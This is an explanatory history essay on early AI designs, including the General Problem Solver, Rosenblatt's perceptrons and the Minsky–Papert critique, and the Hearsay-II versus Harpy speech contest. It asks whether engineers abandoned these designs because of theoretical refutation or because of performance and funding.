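# Why early AI architectures that inspired cognitive science were abandoned by engineers

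## AI programs as theories of the mind, 1956 to 1972

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought when people do them. Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that stores and processes information. The two fields developed together in the 1950s and shared designs for some decades. A program that proved theorems, for example, was both a piece of engineering and a proposal about how people think. Several of those early designs went on to shape psychology after most engineers had stopped using them. They include perceptrons (simple networks that learn to classify patterns), production systems (programs made of if-then rules), blackboard systems (independent modules that cooperate through one shared memory) and symbolic planners (programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal). Engineers may have dropped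 each design because someone had shown it to be wrong, or only because an alternative performed better or cost less, and the reason may differ from one design to another.

An architecture is the fixed organisation of a system's memory, processing and control, as distinct from the knowledge it holds. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his closest collaborator, quotes Newell's definition of it as a fixed set of mechanisms for acquiring content in memory and using it in pursuit of goals. Newell compared the split to the one between hardware and software. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare an architecture to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms stay put while the owner moves the furniture. Designers can draw the line between fixed and changeable parts in different places. Rosenbloom (2025), in *In Search of Insight*, describes a system as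 an architecture plus a set of variations. The distinction matters when judging a failed program, because the architecture may have been sound and the knowledge poor. Experts can also keep a program with a poor architecture working for years by typing in knowledge.

### From proving theorems to explaining people

The Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary symbolic logic, first ran in the summer of 1956. Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, both at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, wrote it with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. About half of the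 38 proofs took less than a minute each.

In the original run, with all the earlier theorems in memory, the program had proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When Newell and colleagues then removed everything but the axioms, it failed to prove the same theorem. When they restored one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People also rely on hints and intermediate results, and Newell and colleagues counted this resemblance as evidence that the program worked somewhat as people do. They acknowledged that they had built it to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data.

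They also made a larger claim about psychology, arguing that to explain a piece of behaviour is to write a program of elementary steps that generates it. They denied that this was a loose comparison of brains with computers. In their view, a program describes behaviour in the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit.

Psychologists had reasons to welcome this. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes a field stuck between two schools around 1950. Behaviourists explained thought by associations learned from experience, so they could explain a person's attempts at an unfamiliar problem only as random trial. Gestalt psychologists replied that people restructure a problem in their minds, but could not spell out how. A running program solved problems through mechanical steps, with no mysterious entity inside it. Ohlsson calls the new standard a sufficiency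 criterion, meaning that a theory of how people solve problems must itself be able to solve them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that Simon and Newell meant it literally when they described machines as thinking and learning. When the mathematician Richard Bellman objected, Simon and Newell answered that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

Sufficiency is a weak test, though, because a machine can reach the right answer by steps no person takes. In their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, which shares its title with their 1972 book, Simon and Newell admitted that the claim that the Logic Theorist explained process as well as result had rested on "slender evidence". They needed a record of the steps people take.

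Newell and colleagues gathered evidence by asking people to think aloud as they worked, in experiments that began in early 1957. They had to defend the method because psychologists had discredited introspection half a century before. They argued that thinking aloud during a task is behavior, just as circling an answer on a test paper is, whereas a subject who introspects offers a theory of his own mind.

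Ohlsson describes how they turned a transcript, or protocol, into a theory. The researcher searches the transcript for the concepts and moves the subject mentions. Together these define a *problem space*, the set of situations and moves the subject is considering. The researcher then maps each remark to a step along a path through that space. For each kind of move, the researcher looks for common features in the situations where the subject made it, and writes an if-then rule to match. Finally, the researcher runs the rules as a computer program and compares the program's path with the subject's.

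One of Simon and Newell's favourite puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, yet many people finish in ten minutes. Simon and Newell found that solvers fill in the letters in roughly the same order. They start with the most constrained column, where 5 + 5 makes T zero and carries a one, which narrows the choices in the next column. This order suits a system that works on one thing at a time and has little short-term memory, because it never has to remember a guess. Simon and Newell attributed most of this regularity to the puzzle itself. They could infer only a few broad features of the solver's fixed machinery: serial processing, a short-term memory of a few symbols, and a large long-term memory that is slow to write to.

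### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

In the summer of 1957, Newell and Simon extracted a procedure they called means-ends analysis from the transcript of one subject working on logic problems. They built a program around it, the General Problem Solver (GPS). The program compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference, picks an operator (an action) that reduces differences of that kind, and applies it. If the operator can't be applied yet, the program sets a subgoal of making it applicable and repeats the procedure for that subgoal.

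The programmer Kjellerstrand has published a small example, adapted from Peter Norvig's textbook version of GPS, in which a parent has to get a son to school in a car with a dead battery. The son is at home and should be at school, so the search starts with the action that would remove this difference, driving him there, which is the last step of the finished plan. Driving requires a working car, which becomes the subgoal. A repair shop can install a battery once it knows the problem and has been paid, but neither condition holds yet. Telling the shop the problem requires a telephone call, the call requires a number, and finding the number requires only a phone book, which the parent has. Looking up the number is therefore an operator that can apply, and the rest of the plan follows from it: look up the number, telephone the shop, tell the shop the problem, give the shop money, have the shop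 install the battery, and drive the son to school.

GPS began with logic problems. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary, includes a trace that ends with the program turning "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS finds the difference in the left-hand part, applies a rule that swaps the two letters, compares the expressions again and finds them identical.

In both problems, the cycle of comparing, choosing and setting subgoals belongs to the architecture, while the phone book and the rules of logic are knowledge. The table listing which operator reduces which difference is also knowledge, and someone had to write a new one for every type of task. This made the General Problem Solver (GPS) less general than its name implied. Ohlsson adds that a theory of how people handle unfamiliar problems cannot assume that they learned the table beforehand. Simon reports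 that the group found ways for GPS to learn which operators suited which differences. This weakens the objection, but the program still needed an initial set of operators and a description of the problem.

A more pressing practical fault was that GPS tended to burrow into a deep pit of subgoals, as Simon puts it, and the upper levels of the program had no way to regain control.

### Four fates of a design

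A design is refuted when a proof or a decisive experiment shows that it cannot do what its makers claimed. GPS came close to being refuted as a psychological theory. James Greeno reported in 1974 that people solving the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, a river-crossing problem, build the solution from short runs of forward moves rather than stacking up subgoals. Ohlsson concludes from this and similar findings that means-ends analysis failed as a general theory. But Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still thought it could serve as a general description of how human cognition is organised, once theorists added an account of practice and of variability in behaviour.

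A rival program can also outperform a design without refuting the theory behind it. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang (1960) tackled the same theorems with a method that did not try to imitate people. It removes the logical connectives from a statement one by one until only letters remain, and a trivial check then shows whether the statement is a theorem. On an IBM 704, the program proved over 200 theorems of *Principia* in less than three minutes, excluding input and output time. It needed less than half a minute for the 52 theorems used in the earlier test. Newell's group had defended selective search by estimating that an exhaustive algorithm would need hundreds or thousands of years. Wang replied that they had chosen a particularly inefficient algorithm for the comparison.

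The two groups used different computers, so the times do not measure the methods alone. But Wang's program proved all 52 theorems, which is hard to dispute as an engineering result. It settled little about psychology, because nobody supposed that people prove theorems Wang's way. It did, however, undermine one argument by Newell and colleagues, that theirs was the only program able to do such tasks in reasonable time and therefore the only definite hypothesis available.

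Engineers absorbed GPS's design into later systems, keeping its mechanisms but dropping its name, so a count of programs called GPS would miss this reuse. The planner STRIPS used GPS's means-ends analysis. Langley and colleagues also identify the method in two later architectures: PRODIGY, which relied on it to search for solutions, and ICARUS, which falls back on a variant when no stored skill fits. Newell's last system, Soar, adopted and extended GPS's idea of the problem space.

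Other designs survive only as psychological models, including one from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that players follow one line of moves until they can judge the position, then return to the starting position and try another line. A program can do better by keeping a list of every position it has reached and always resuming from the most promising one. Simon and Newell reported that MATER, a program for finding checkmates, used this method and appeared a good deal more efficient than the human strategy. People do not use it because they cannot hold the list in short-term memory. A psychologist modeling human players has good reason to build in that limit, but an engineer does not, so they can reasonably choose different designs.

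### Theory or selection

Engineering selection is the hypothesis that engineers keep or abandon designs because of measured performance, cost, fit with the available hardware and funders' criteria, rather than theoretical findings. Historians can test it using the dates when engineers abandoned a design and the reasons they gave. If the hypothesis is right, engineers should have left after the design scored worse than a competitor, cost too much or lost its funding, whether or not anyone could explain why it lost. If theoretical findings were the cause instead, engineers should have left after a proof or a decisive experiment and given that finding as their reason. It would be evidence against engineering selection if they dropped a design after a theorem while its scores were still the best. The theoretical explanation would be weaker if they kept working on a design that a theorem had supposedly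 finished, or returned to it once computers grew cheaper.

The thinking-aloud method declined for both intellectual and practical reasons. According to Ohlsson, each analysis explained how one person solved one problem, and nobody found a way to combine the analyses into general laws. The work was also laborious. A single solution could take 10 to 30 hours to analyse, and Newell and Simon's treatment of one 20-minute transcript runs to 95 pages. In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) tried to automate the work, with what Simon calls only partial success.

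The order of events suggests that no theorem led Newell and his colleagues to abandon GPS. Newell was publishing on the control of problem-solving programs by 1962, and in the middle of the decade the group began to see production systems as a way to overcome the trouble GPS had with subgoals. Greeno's experiment came years later. GPS had not lost a contest either. Its makers moved on because they could see it wasting effort, a judgement of its performance that did not rest on a score. Their opinion of it as psychology changed for a different reason. By 1971 Simon and Newell had data from a wider range of tasks, and they described means-ends analysis as a special case of the more general ways people extract information from a problem.

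## Perceptrons and the first rejection of neural networks, 1957 to 1973

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple networks cannot compute. The proofs are correct, and the book is usually given as the reason researchers gave up neural networks. The General Problem Solver faded without any theorem against it, so the perceptron is the best available test of whether a theoretical finding can end a design. However, two of the three main research groups had stopped working on neural networks about three years before the book came out, and their members gave other reasons for leaving.

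### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, started the perceptron project in 1957 as a model of how a brain might learn to recognise things. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the participants, describes the first machine, the Mark 1, which filled a room. The machine had 400 light-sensitive cells for a retina, 512 *association units* and eight *response units*. The connections from the retina to the association units had fixed strengths and ran at random, because Rosenblatt believed that the eye was wired that way. Only the connections from the association units to the response units could change. A small motor turned the dial that stored each adjustable strength, or *weight*.

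A response unit multiplies each input *v* by its weight *w* and adds up the products. If the sum reaches a threshold θ, the unit outputs 1; otherwise it outputs 0. After each example, a trainer compares the output *o* with the correct answer *t*, and each weight changes by η(*t* − *o*)*v*, where η is a step size between 0 and 1. A weight therefore changes only when the answer is wrong and its input was nonzero.

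For example, a unit might have three inputs with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.25. The trainer shows it a pattern that switches on the first and third inputs, and the correct answer is 1. The sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. The rule adds 0.25 to the first and third weights, which become 0.45 and 0.35, and leaves the second at 0.6. The same pattern now gives a sum of 0.8, so the unit outputs 1. The change may cause an error on a pattern the unit previously got right, so the trainer keeps going through the examples until no errors remain.

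Rosenblatt proved that this process always ends, provided that some set of weights gets every example right and that training keeps returning to every example. Minsky did not believe it at first, and later said how much he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. The proof does not show how long training will take or whether a suitable set of weights exists.

In July 1958, before the Mark 1 existed, the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the project, showed the press a simulation on an IBM computer. The simulation distinguished squares on the left of its field from squares on the right in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Distinguishing left from right suited the perceptron unusually well because it grouped pictures by how many retina cells they shared. But it could not recognise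 a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape, and Rosenblatt admitted this limitation in print more than once.

Two groups in California also built machines. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff devised a learning rule similar to Rosenblatt's, which corrects a unit in proportion to its error, measured on the sum before the threshold. Their largest machine, a Madaline, had 1,000 weights. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen's group built Minos, with 6,600 weights stored in magnetic cores. Both groups kept the learning but were already discarding Rosenblatt's random wiring, the part of his design that he had taken from the brain science of the mid-1950s. Widrow recalled taking his suitcase-sized device to Cornell and giving the Mark 1 a small problem, which it had great trouble solving. The SRI group put fixed filters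 in front of the trained units, following newer research on vision in cats and frogs.

### What the theorems cover

The best-known limit concerns exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is on. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it. Each of the four input patterns then imposes a condition.

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
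|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first condition makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ. Then w₁ + w₂ must exceed θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

The remedy is to add a second unit that fires only when both inputs are on (weights of 1 and 1, threshold 1.5) and connect it to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and direct weights of 1, so it receives 1 from either input alone and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 from both together.

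All of this was known before 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain the limits of single-layer networks and gave the remedy. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, points out that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, and that Minsky's own 1954 doctoral thesis described many networks that did so. Liu calls the story that exclusive-or ended the field a myth. Even Rosenblatt's full machine can compute exclusive-or, because an association unit connected to both inputs can serve as the extra unit.

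Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture a single association unit needs to receive. They studied networks with one trained layer and no loops, and they limited the number of retina points that could feed each association unit. The largest number of points feeding any one unit is the *order* of the perceptron. They thought parallel computation was interesting only if it combined simple, local pieces of information, and they acknowledged that "if we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory."

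Parity, the question of whether the number of active points is odd or even, is the worst case because at least one association unit must receive every point on the retina. Exclusive-or is parity on a retina of two points. Connectedness, the question of whether the active points form a single figure, is nearly as bad. The number of points that at least one unit must receive grows without limit as the retina grows, and is already many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100 points.

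The argument for connectedness is the exclusive-or proof with the two ends of a long figure in place of the inputs. It is easiest to follow when each association unit receives only a small round patch of the retina. Each end of the figure can take one of two forms, and the ends are so far apart that no unit receives both. At first the figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves two pieces again. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron's total must be below the threshold for the first figure, and changing either end alone must raise it to the threshold or above. Because each change affects only the units near that end, changing both ends adds the two increases. The total is then higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the two pieces as one connected figure.

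These results could count heavily against the perceptron as an engineering device but hardly at all against it as a model of human perception. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or tell at a glance which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. A model of human perception could therefore fail at such tasks without being a poor model. Minsky and Papert were judging a device, and they pointed out that an ordinary serial program handles both tasks easily and needs very little memory to test connectedness.

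Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several trained layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem and that someone might still find a powerful convergence theorem. Widrow thought they had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it incapable of anything. His own group had been working on more complicated networks for years.

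### Why each group stopped

Widrow's group could not find a general rule for training those more complicated networks. In the early 1960s it had a method for training two layers, which adjusted whichever units needed the least change. The method worked in small experiments with four units, but it was not guaranteed to work. The group, Widrow told Olazaran, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Hoff left around 1965. By then the learning rule was working well in other applications. A single unit without its threshold makes an adaptive filter, which can lower an antenna's sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories put adaptive filters into modems, where by Widrow's account they quadrupled the data a telephone line could carry, and used them to cancel echoes on long-distance calls. Widrow turned to adaptive filters too. Like the mechanisms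 of the General Problem Solver, his rule stayed in use as a part of other people's systems.

Rosen's group at SRI had Army money from 1960. In one trial, Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 classes. A projector fault ended the test after 75 passes through the slides, when Minos was still making about five errors a pass on the same slides it had trained on. Nils Nilsson, who worked on the group's theory, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure was known for training an entire layered machine. The Army contract ended in January 1966. Rosen recalled that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time." The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, learned the programming language LISP from him, and proposed to build a mobile robot. Rosen needed at least eighteen months to sell the robot to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense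 Department's research funder. He had to win over people who disliked perceptrons and knew what the group had been working on.

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons at Cornell University, where he had moved in 1959. He built a larger one called Tobermory, after a talking cat in a story by Saki. According to Liu, it had four layers and 12,000 weights, but by the time Rosenblatt finished it, digital computers could simulate perceptrons faster than purpose-built machines could run them. He never found a sponsor for the bigger projects he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official at the time, said ONR's grants were 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. In Denicoff's view, Rosenblatt never attracted that much because he offered no large practical payoff, and he had failed to raise more money well before the 1969 book. Marshall Yovits, who had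 funded the project at ONR in its early years, thought a larger machine would have been pointless.

Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, instead remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. He blamed their loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to work of direct military relevance. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though O'Brien may have been counting Rosenblatt's other projects, which included experiments on memory transfer in rats. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971. Block's review remained the only substantial reply to the book from Rosenblatt's side.

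### Money and the standing of symbolic AI

ARPA supplied about 75 per cent of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. Most of it went to symbolic AI, the approach of the Logic Theorist and its successors, at MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The funding also brought computers. The network group at SRI got its first machine for simulations in June 1964, four years into its project.

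Minsky and Papert acknowledged that funding was among their motives. Minsky said that the network researchers had been "trying to get money to build bigger machines" that did not seem to be going anywhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that seeing money and effort wasted on misleading applications had partly motivated *Perceptrons*. But when Olazaran suggested to Minsky that ARPA had refused to fund networks, Minsky called this a myth and said, "The problem is that there were no good ideas."

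Olazaran argues that the theorems alone could not have settled the dispute, since Block and Widrow both had reasonable answers to them. The critics won because they could point to a rival programme with results, computers and a rich sponsor, while most of the people who might have replied had already changed fields. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) later attributed the official reading of the debate, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, to symbolic AI's need to establish itself as the legitimate approach.

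The hostility was older than the book. Minsky and Rosenblatt, who had attended the same high school, quarrelled publicly at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In a 1961 survey, Minsky wrote that networks of this kind could probably never learn to recognise figures made of two separate parts, the connectedness problem that the book raised eight years later. Liu reports Nilsson's recollection that when he was applying for a job at SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him that work on neural networks was "premature" and could damage his reputation. Liu also quotes the brain theorist Michael Arbib, who believed that funding and fashion had moved to symbolic methods by the time the book appeared.

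This evidence shows that networks had a poor reputation in some quarters by 1961, but not that the reputation drove anyone out, and Nilsson took the job. Olazaran follows a school of sociologists who hold that technical superiority is the outcome of a scientific controversy and so can never be its cause. His method therefore rules out technical limitations as the explanation before the interviews begin, even though his own witnesses keep giving that explanation. Widrow and Rosen told him that they could not train a second layer, not that Minsky had out-argued them.

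### An obstacle without a proof

Rosenblatt had included the same difficulty in a list of fifteen open problems in 1962. Nilsson recalled, in a passage quoted by Liu, that Rosen used to sit in his office at SRI simulating one scheme after another by hand on squared paper, and that none worked. Part of the trouble was that a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to an early weight usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation, the method behind the revival of the 1980s, needs units that respond smoothly. Paul Werbos, a Harvard doctoral student, took an early version of it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and got no encouragement.

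The strongest argument for the mathematics is that it showed how much depended on finding a way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert proved that, for tasks like connectedness, adding more association units of the same kind would not help, although an engineer in the early 1960s could have hoped that a bigger Mark 1 would do better. That left several trained layers as the obvious way forward. Nobody had proved this impossible, but the unsolved problem affected the people working on it much as a bad test result would have. Each year of effort achieved less, while other work was succeeding. The test results were limited. Nobody ran Minos against a symbolic vision program on the same pictures, and the reports on Minos are so incomplete that Olazaran found its performance very hard to assess.

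Weak hardware is the other common explanation, but Minsky and Papert disagreed about it. Minsky thought that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation, while Papert said that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s could have been done in 1970 "with ease". For small networks, the arithmetic supports Papert. Minsky estimated that the method needed about 100,000 repetitions. With 100 weights and ten arithmetic steps for each, that comes to 100 million steps, or about 17 minutes on a computer that performs 100,000 a second, a modest speed for a large machine of the time. Hardware was a more serious obstacle for large networks. Rosenblatt had called the Mark 1's motors and wiring "intolerable solutions for very large systems", and Liu doubts that anybody could have done much with backpropagation in the 1970s even if they had known of it. Weak hardware can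 therefore explain the lack of big, useful networks, but not why nobody had trained a small two-layer network by a general method.

The lack of a training method therefore explains most of what happened at Stanford and SRI. Funding determined when SRI stopped its neural network work and limited the size of Rosenblatt's later machines, and the success of symbolic AI gave the SRI group another field to move into. The theorems came too late to influence Widrow or Rosen, and Rosenblatt continued his work despite them. All this fits engineering selection better than refutation, although the engineers and their sponsors made the selection without a common test.

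They probably did more to put off newcomers. Minsky claimed in 1981 that the book had ended a literature of several thousand papers, and that no significant paper had appeared for the next ten years. He was exaggerating, since a few researchers carried on through the 1970s, and Widrow remembered the book as stirring up interest in networks "in a negative way". But a student choosing a subject after 1969 would have found few teachers and little to read. In 1973 Richard Duda and Peter Hart, both of the old SRI group, published a textbook on pattern classification that became a classic. According to Liu, it contained little about neural networks, and half of it covered the analysis of visual scenes.

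## Hearsay-II against Harpy in the speech contest of 1971 to 1976

Speech researchers tested rival systems on the same task, which engineers and their sponsors had never done with the perceptron machines before giving them up. In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell proposed that ARPA spend five years on computers that understand spoken sentences, and it set numerical targets for the work. Two of the systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy, came from one laboratory at Carnegie-Mellon University. Hearsay-II was a blackboard system, and its builders called the modules that shared the blackboard *knowledge sources*. Harpy combined nearly all its knowledge into a single network before use, then searched that network with a simple procedure. In the final tests Harpy made fewer errors than Hearsay-II and needed a third of the computation.

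### The targets

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list the study group's requirements in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. A system had to accept connected speech, in which words run together without pauses, from many cooperative speakers of General American. The room would be quiet and the microphone good, and the system could be tuned slightly to each speaker. The vocabulary was 1,000 words, and the group allowed "a highly artificial syntax" and a tightly constrained task. Semantic errors had to stay below 10%. The system had to run in a few times real time on a machine that executed 100 million instructions a second. Raj Reddy, who led the speech work at Carnegie-Mellon, puts this at about 300 million instructions for each second of speech in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Carnegie-Mellon's first system, Hearsay-I, had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words.

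Hearsay-II answered spoken questions, such as "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?", about a collection of AI abstracts. Its builders counted an answer as correct if the system sent the database the same query that a perfect transcript would have produced, so a misheard word caused a semantic error only if it changed the query.

Harpy did the same task as Hearsay-II, with the same 1,011 words and grammar. The two systems shared the programs that cut the sound into short segments and labelled them. They differed mainly in how they organised the later processing, which makes this one of the closest comparisons of two architectures in early AI.

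### How Hearsay-II worked

Speakers vary, rooms are noisy and theories of speech are incomplete, so a program makes mistakes at every stage between the sound wave and the meaning. Hearsay-II's designers planned for this by using one kind of knowledge to correct mistakes made with another.

The blackboard had several levels, from sound segments through syllables, words and word sequences up to phrases. Everything on it was a *hypothesis*, a guess that a particular syllable, word or phrase occurred between two points in time. Each hypothesis had a *credibility* rating from 0 to 100.

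Suppose the program cannot determine whether a phrase began with "till" or "tell", or whether it ended with "rings" or "brings", but has clearly identified "Bob" in between. The blackboard then holds five hypotheses at the word level, two competing for the start, one for the middle and two competing for the end. At the phrase level it holds four: "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings". All four link to the same hypothesis for "Bob", so the program has to recognise that word only once. Neighbouring hypotheses also affect one another's credibility. Identifying a word as an adjective, for example, makes it more credible that the next word is an adjective or a noun.

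The September 1976 version of Hearsay-II had about a dozen knowledge sources. Each consisted of a condition and an action, like an if-then rule, but both parts could be programs of any size. One knowledge source turned segments into syllables. A new syllable triggered another, which looked up the words that contained it. Others joined words into sequences, checked the sequences against the grammar, predicted which words could come before or after a phrase, and compared each prediction with the sound. No knowledge source called another directly, so a researcher could add or remove one without rewriting the rest.

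Erman and Lesser (1978), in *Hearsay-II*, report that more than 200 tasks were often waiting to run. A scheduler gave each task a priority and ran the highest-priority task first. It estimated a task's value from the hypotheses that had triggered it, the changes it would probably make, and the quality of the best hypotheses already on the blackboard. The designers called this *opportunistic* problem solving because the program could start wherever its evidence was strongest and work outwards in both directions.

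Erman and colleagues trace a run on the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" From the sound alone, Hearsay-II found four of the six words, along with 86 wrong ones. It then searched for likely sequences, and the two best were the opening "are", rated 97, and the closing "and Feldman", rated 90. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and comparing them with the sound eliminated 277. Of the remaining words, "Reddy" had the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", was rated 65.

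The program recorded both "are Reddy" and "are any", but the scheduler set them aside and worked on the end of the sentence. "Feigenbaum" fitted well in front of "and Feldman", and "by" fitted in front of that. When the program added "any" in front of "by", it found "are any" already on the blackboard and joined the two pieces into a complete sentence. It tried rivals such as "are Reddy cited by" for a while, ran out of promising tasks and accepted the correct sentence. The good evidence at the end of the question had made up for a misleading word near the beginning.

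### How Harpy worked

Reddy's group built several systems to learn about the design, intending to throw them away. Reddy estimates that the design choices allowed between a million and a hundred million possible systems, too many to settle by argument. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in June 1972, already had a blackboard. James Baker's Dragon followed in April 1974. It put all the knowledge into one network with probabilities on the transitions, an early use of the hidden Markov models that later dominated the field. Dragon examined every path through the network, so it was guaranteed to find the best one. Over a range of tasks, it got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for Hearsay-I, but it ran five to ten times more slowly.

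Harpy's design came from an analysis of which features of these two systems had helped. According to Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped the transition probabilities, and it followed only a few of the best paths.

A separate program built the network before anyone spoke. Erman and colleagues illustrate the process with a toy grammar that has six sentences, including "please help me" and "please show us everything". The program first turns the grammar into a network of words, in which "please" appears once and then branches to "help" and "show". Next it replaces each word with a small graph of its possible pronunciations. Finally it applies rules for the junctions between words, because neighbouring sounds affect each other. In "please show", the *z* sound at the end of "please" tends to merge into the *sh* of "show".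 Each path from start to finish in the completed network is one way of pronouncing one sentence. For the full language of 1,011 words, the process took 13 hours on a PDP-10 computer and produced a network of 15,000 nodes, each labelled with a speech sound.

Harpy's knowledge was *compiled* in advance, so during recognition it only had to select which paths to keep. Hearsay-II used its knowledge *interpretively*, repeatedly selecting which piece to apply next as it processed speech.

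### Beam search in three steps

Harpy chose its paths by *beam search*, which moves through the network from left to right and adds up how badly each path fits the sound. After every step it drops any path whose total is worse than the best by more than a fixed amount, the *beam width*.

The table below shows an invented example with a beam width of 3, in which low costs mean a good fit. Each step covers a whole word to keep the example short, whereas Harpy's steps covered single segments of sound. The grammar allows "something" after "tell Bob" but not after "till Bob".

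| Step | Path | Earlier cost | Cost of new word | Total | Limit (best total + 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | till | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | kept |
| 1 | tell | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | kept |
| 1 | tall | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 | dropped |
| 2 | till Bob | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | kept |
| 2 | till dawn | 3 | 7 | 10 | 8 | dropped |
| 2 | tell Bob | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | kept |
| 3 | till Bob rings | 5 | 7 | 12 | 11 | dropped |
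| 3 | till Bob brings | 5 | 5 | 10 | 11 | kept |
| 3 | tell Bob something | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 | kept |

"Till" is ahead after the first two steps, but "tell Bob something" has the lowest total at the end. With a beam width of less than 1, the search would have dropped "tell" at the first step and finished with "till Bob brings". A wider beam makes such mistakes rarer but takes more computation. When two paths reach the same node, the search keeps only the one with the lower total. The two "Bob"s here are separate nodes because different words can follow them.

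When a sound was difficult and many paths had similar totals, the search kept them all and slowed down. It sped up when one path was clearly ahead. Harpy usually matched only about 3% of its 15,000 nodes, or some 450, against each segment, and it never had to go back and repair an earlier choice. But it gave up Dragon's guarantee, because the correct path could fall outside the beam at any step.

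### The results

ARPA's programme ended in September 1976 with scores for four systems. Two were Hearsay-II and Harpy. The third, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), came from the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman and answered questions about travel plans. The fourth, from the System Development Corporation (SDC), retrieved data. SRI also worked on a system, but it ran only with a simulated word recogniser and so has no score.

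| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Words the grammar allowed next, on average | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 3 men, 2 women | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1 man | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| SDC | 1 man | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 3 men | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |

Erman and colleagues, who include Reddy, call Harpy the only system that clearly met the targets. The scores of HWIM and SDC are hard to compare with the others because their grammars allowed three to six times as many words at each point and neither system was tuned to its speakers. Hearsay-II and Harpy can be compared directly on the simpler grammar, where Hearsay-II had an error rate of 9% and Harpy 5%. Hearsay-II's error rate on the harder grammar was 26%, but the table has no Harpy result for that grammar.

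The difference between 9% and 5% is weak evidence by itself. On 22 sentences, 9% is two mistakes, and a system with a true error rate of 5% would make at least two about 30% of the time. Reddy also reports a larger sample, in which Hearsay-II used the same grammar as Harpy and misinterpreted 16% of about 100 utterances from its training data. The difference between 16% and 5% is unlikely to be due to chance, and a system should do better on training data than on new speech. Yet in the same article Reddy describes the two systems as similarly accurate.

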